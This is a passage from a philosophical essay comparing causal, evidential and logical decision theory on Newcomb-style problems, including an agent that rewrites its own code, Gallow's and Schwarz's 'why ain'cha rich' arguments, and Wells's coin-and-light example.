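A defender can answer that CDT itself doesn't single out any particular time. An agent following CDT always considers what it can still affect, and 7:00 matters only because this agent could first change its code then. Suppose, similarly, that one examiner collected a student's essay at 6:00 and another will collect it at 8:00. Improving the essay at 7:00 can raise only the second mark, so it would be foolish to pay $1,000 for improvements that only the first examiner would have cared about. It may be luck that the student wasn't free to work on the essay earlier, but that doesn't make the difference between the examiners arbitrary.

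The defender can accept that the agent would have done better to rewrite itself at 5:00. But it did not, and wishing it had gives it no influence over the 6:00 scan. The rewrite at 7:00 does influence what the agent will do at 9:00.

The critic will object that the first examiner should mark the essay she expects the student to finish, not the 6:00 draft. If her expectations are accurate, students who improve their essays at 7:00 will have received better marks from her. The comparison with deadlines then favors neither side, because we still have to decide whether to treat the mark as fixed while the student decides what to do.

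Removing the date still leaves a choice of this kind, because a theory that evaluates whole policies has to specify which beliefs to evaluate them with. Meacham admits that using an agent's *first* beliefs rather than its last seems arbitrary, and prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence at all, but it is not obvious what those would be. CDT at least has a simple reason for using the agent's beliefs at 7:00, since those are the beliefs it has when it makes the decision.

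### What does one-boxing on an old prediction achieve?

According to CDT, an agent that one-boxes after a 6:00 scan gives up $1,000 without causing any gain. Wells illustrates this with an observer who puts the million in the opaque box for people who appear to have blue eyes. Each month, a blue-eyed person takes one box and a green-eyed person takes both. The blue-eyed person becomes far richer, but still gives up $1,000 a month. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for a similar reason. If the predictor looks for a brain property that one-boxers tend to have, people with that property get a chance at the million and people without it usually don't. An agent at 7:00 can't change what its code was like at 6:00, just as the people in Wells's example can't change the eye color they were born with.

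However, the two cases differ in a way that matters to the critics. EDT agrees that one should take both boxes from the observer, because people know their own eye color and learn nothing about it by choosing. But a 6:00 scan of the agent's code shows how it will reason about the boxes, so its choice is evidence of what the scan found. Logical decision theorists would add that the scan's result and the choice depend on the same reasoning, while eye color does not depend on that reasoning.

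Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. They agree that there is some connection between choosing well and getting rich, but not on whose winnings to compare. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages are:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| With the boxes that one-boxers face (99% full) | $990,000 | $991,000 |
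| With the boxes that two-boxers face (1% full) | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares the $990,000 that one-boxers win on average with the $11,000 that two-boxers win. Chloe thinks this is unfair because Erica was offered more money. She compares the two choices with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and two-boxing always wins $1,000 more. By Erica's method, the successor's exception for old predictions costs it $979,000 each time it applies, while by Chloe's method the exception gains it $1,000.

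Chloe's first proposal has its own problem, because it makes both choices irrational in the following game. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. Someone who always chooses the black door wins an average of $20, but could have averaged $80 with the same placement of the money by always choosing the white one. The reverse is true of someone who always chooses white. Chloe eventually concludes that the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with, indicates rationality.

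### Do both sides assume what they want to prove?

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that comparisons of this kind are relevant only among people who face the same choice, and that each theory comes with its own view of what "the same choice" means. Schwarz's opponent here is the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing and groups people by the information they have when they choose. Schwarz groups them by the facts they cannot control, including what is in the boxes. Supporters of functional decision theory group everyone who meets the same general type of problem. Each way of grouping people produces different winners:

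| People face the same choice if they have ... | Richer group when one box is opaque | Richer group when both are transparent |
|---|---|---|
| the same information | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| the same amounts in the boxes | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| the same general type of problem | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz defends the second grouping by saying that practical rationality means making the best of the situation one is in. But Schwarz admits to having no argument for it that doesn't beg the question, and thinks there is none for the other two groupings either.

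The baseball bets lead to the same disagreement. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that Arntzenius averages the bettors' returns over the wrong population. Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, winning $2 instead of $1 or losing $1 instead of $2. Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent. It does need careful handling. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and a bettor plans to back the Red Sox if told "you will win" and the Yankees if told "you will lose". Either announcement would be false, so Meacham's version excludes such people.

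The objection to the successor has the same weakness. The successor earns $1,000 where others earn $1,000,000, but this counts against CDT only if it is fair to compare agents who found different amounts in the box. The charge of arbitrariness isn't neutral either, though it may look more neutral because it relies only on the principle that similar cases should be treated alike. The 6:00 and 8:00 scans are similar in accuracy but differ in whether the rewrite affects them. Calling the date arbitrary assumes that this difference doesn't matter, and a causal decision theorist thinks it matters more than anything else.

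The defense is no more neutral, because when a defender says that one-boxing on an old prediction achieves nothing, "achieves" means "causes". According to Arbital, logical decision theorists do not believe that taking only the opaque box causes the million to be in it. They calculate what to do differently, so judging their choice only by its causal effects begs the question. They regard any method of imagining what would have happened as a tool that we can choose for its usefulness, because no alternative worlds exist for us to inspect. A causal decision theorist could reply that a tool for making decisions should hold fixed whatever we cannot influence.

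Arbital also reports an argument by the computer scientist Gary Drescher that present actions settle more about the past than this reply suggests. If you raise your hand today, you settle whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it. In the same sense, an agent that installs one-boxing at 7:00 settles whether its 6:00 code was going to do so, which is what the 6:00 predictor was trying to predict. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that it gives the agent any reason to act, because the rewrite changes neither the scan nor the money.

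Wells tries to avoid the deadlock with a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and must accept what is inside in either case. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay, then sets a light:

| | Player expected to pay | Player expected to take it for free |
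|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | On or off at random | On |
| Bill in the box | Off | On or off at random |

The player sees the light before choosing, unless she pays $2,000 not to. If the predictor is infallible and the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that it contains the check, so EDT values paying at $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill, so EDT values that at about $2,667. If the light is off, EDT values paying at about −$3,667 and taking the box for free at about −$4,000. EDT therefore recommends paying for the box whether the light is on or off. A follower of EDT who foresees this spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and loses an average of $1,000 per game. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000.

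The causal reasoners did not have better boxes, because the coin gave everyone the same odds. Wells concludes that EDT is false. But a logical decision theory that evaluates whole policies would also take the box for free, since its policy has no connection with the coin. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer CDT to a logical theory that one-boxes on old predictions. It is also unclear how much one example can establish. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, describes another problem in which EDT predictably does worse, but points out that for almost any two theories, there are cases where each does better than the other.

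### A smaller loss and the same disagreement

On a more moderate view, the rewrite removes most of CDT's practical disadvantage and leaves the philosophical disagreement unchanged. The practical claim depends on how common old predictions are. Suppose that 1% of predictions are old, the agent can tell which ones, and all the predictors are right 99% of the time. The successor then wins an average of about $980,000, compared with $11,000 for an agent that never rewrites itself and $990,000 for one that always one-boxes, so the rewrite achieves 99% of the possible improvement. This estimate is less reassuring if other people can choose which information their predictions use, because a retro blackmailer has a reason to look for old code.

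The moderate view is better supported on the disagreement of principle. When the successor faces an old prediction, causal decision theorists give their usual argument for taking both boxes, which is that the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000. People who already accepted that argument will not be troubled by the successor's empty boxes, and people who thought it was a mistake will find the same mistake in fewer cases. If it is a mistake, one case is enough to show that CDT can give bad advice, however rare that case is.

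How often CDT loses on old predictions matters to an engineer deciding what to build, and it may also matter to a philosopher who, like Meacham, compares theories by weighing their faults. Meacham accepts that some form of standard decision theory may be the best available, since the alternatives have faults too. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory, for instance, would have a person leave $1,000 behind in a transparent box, and would send the alcoholic to the bar even though she expects to drink there. A critic who weighs theories this way can count the loss on old predictions as a fault in CDT without rejecting the theory for it.
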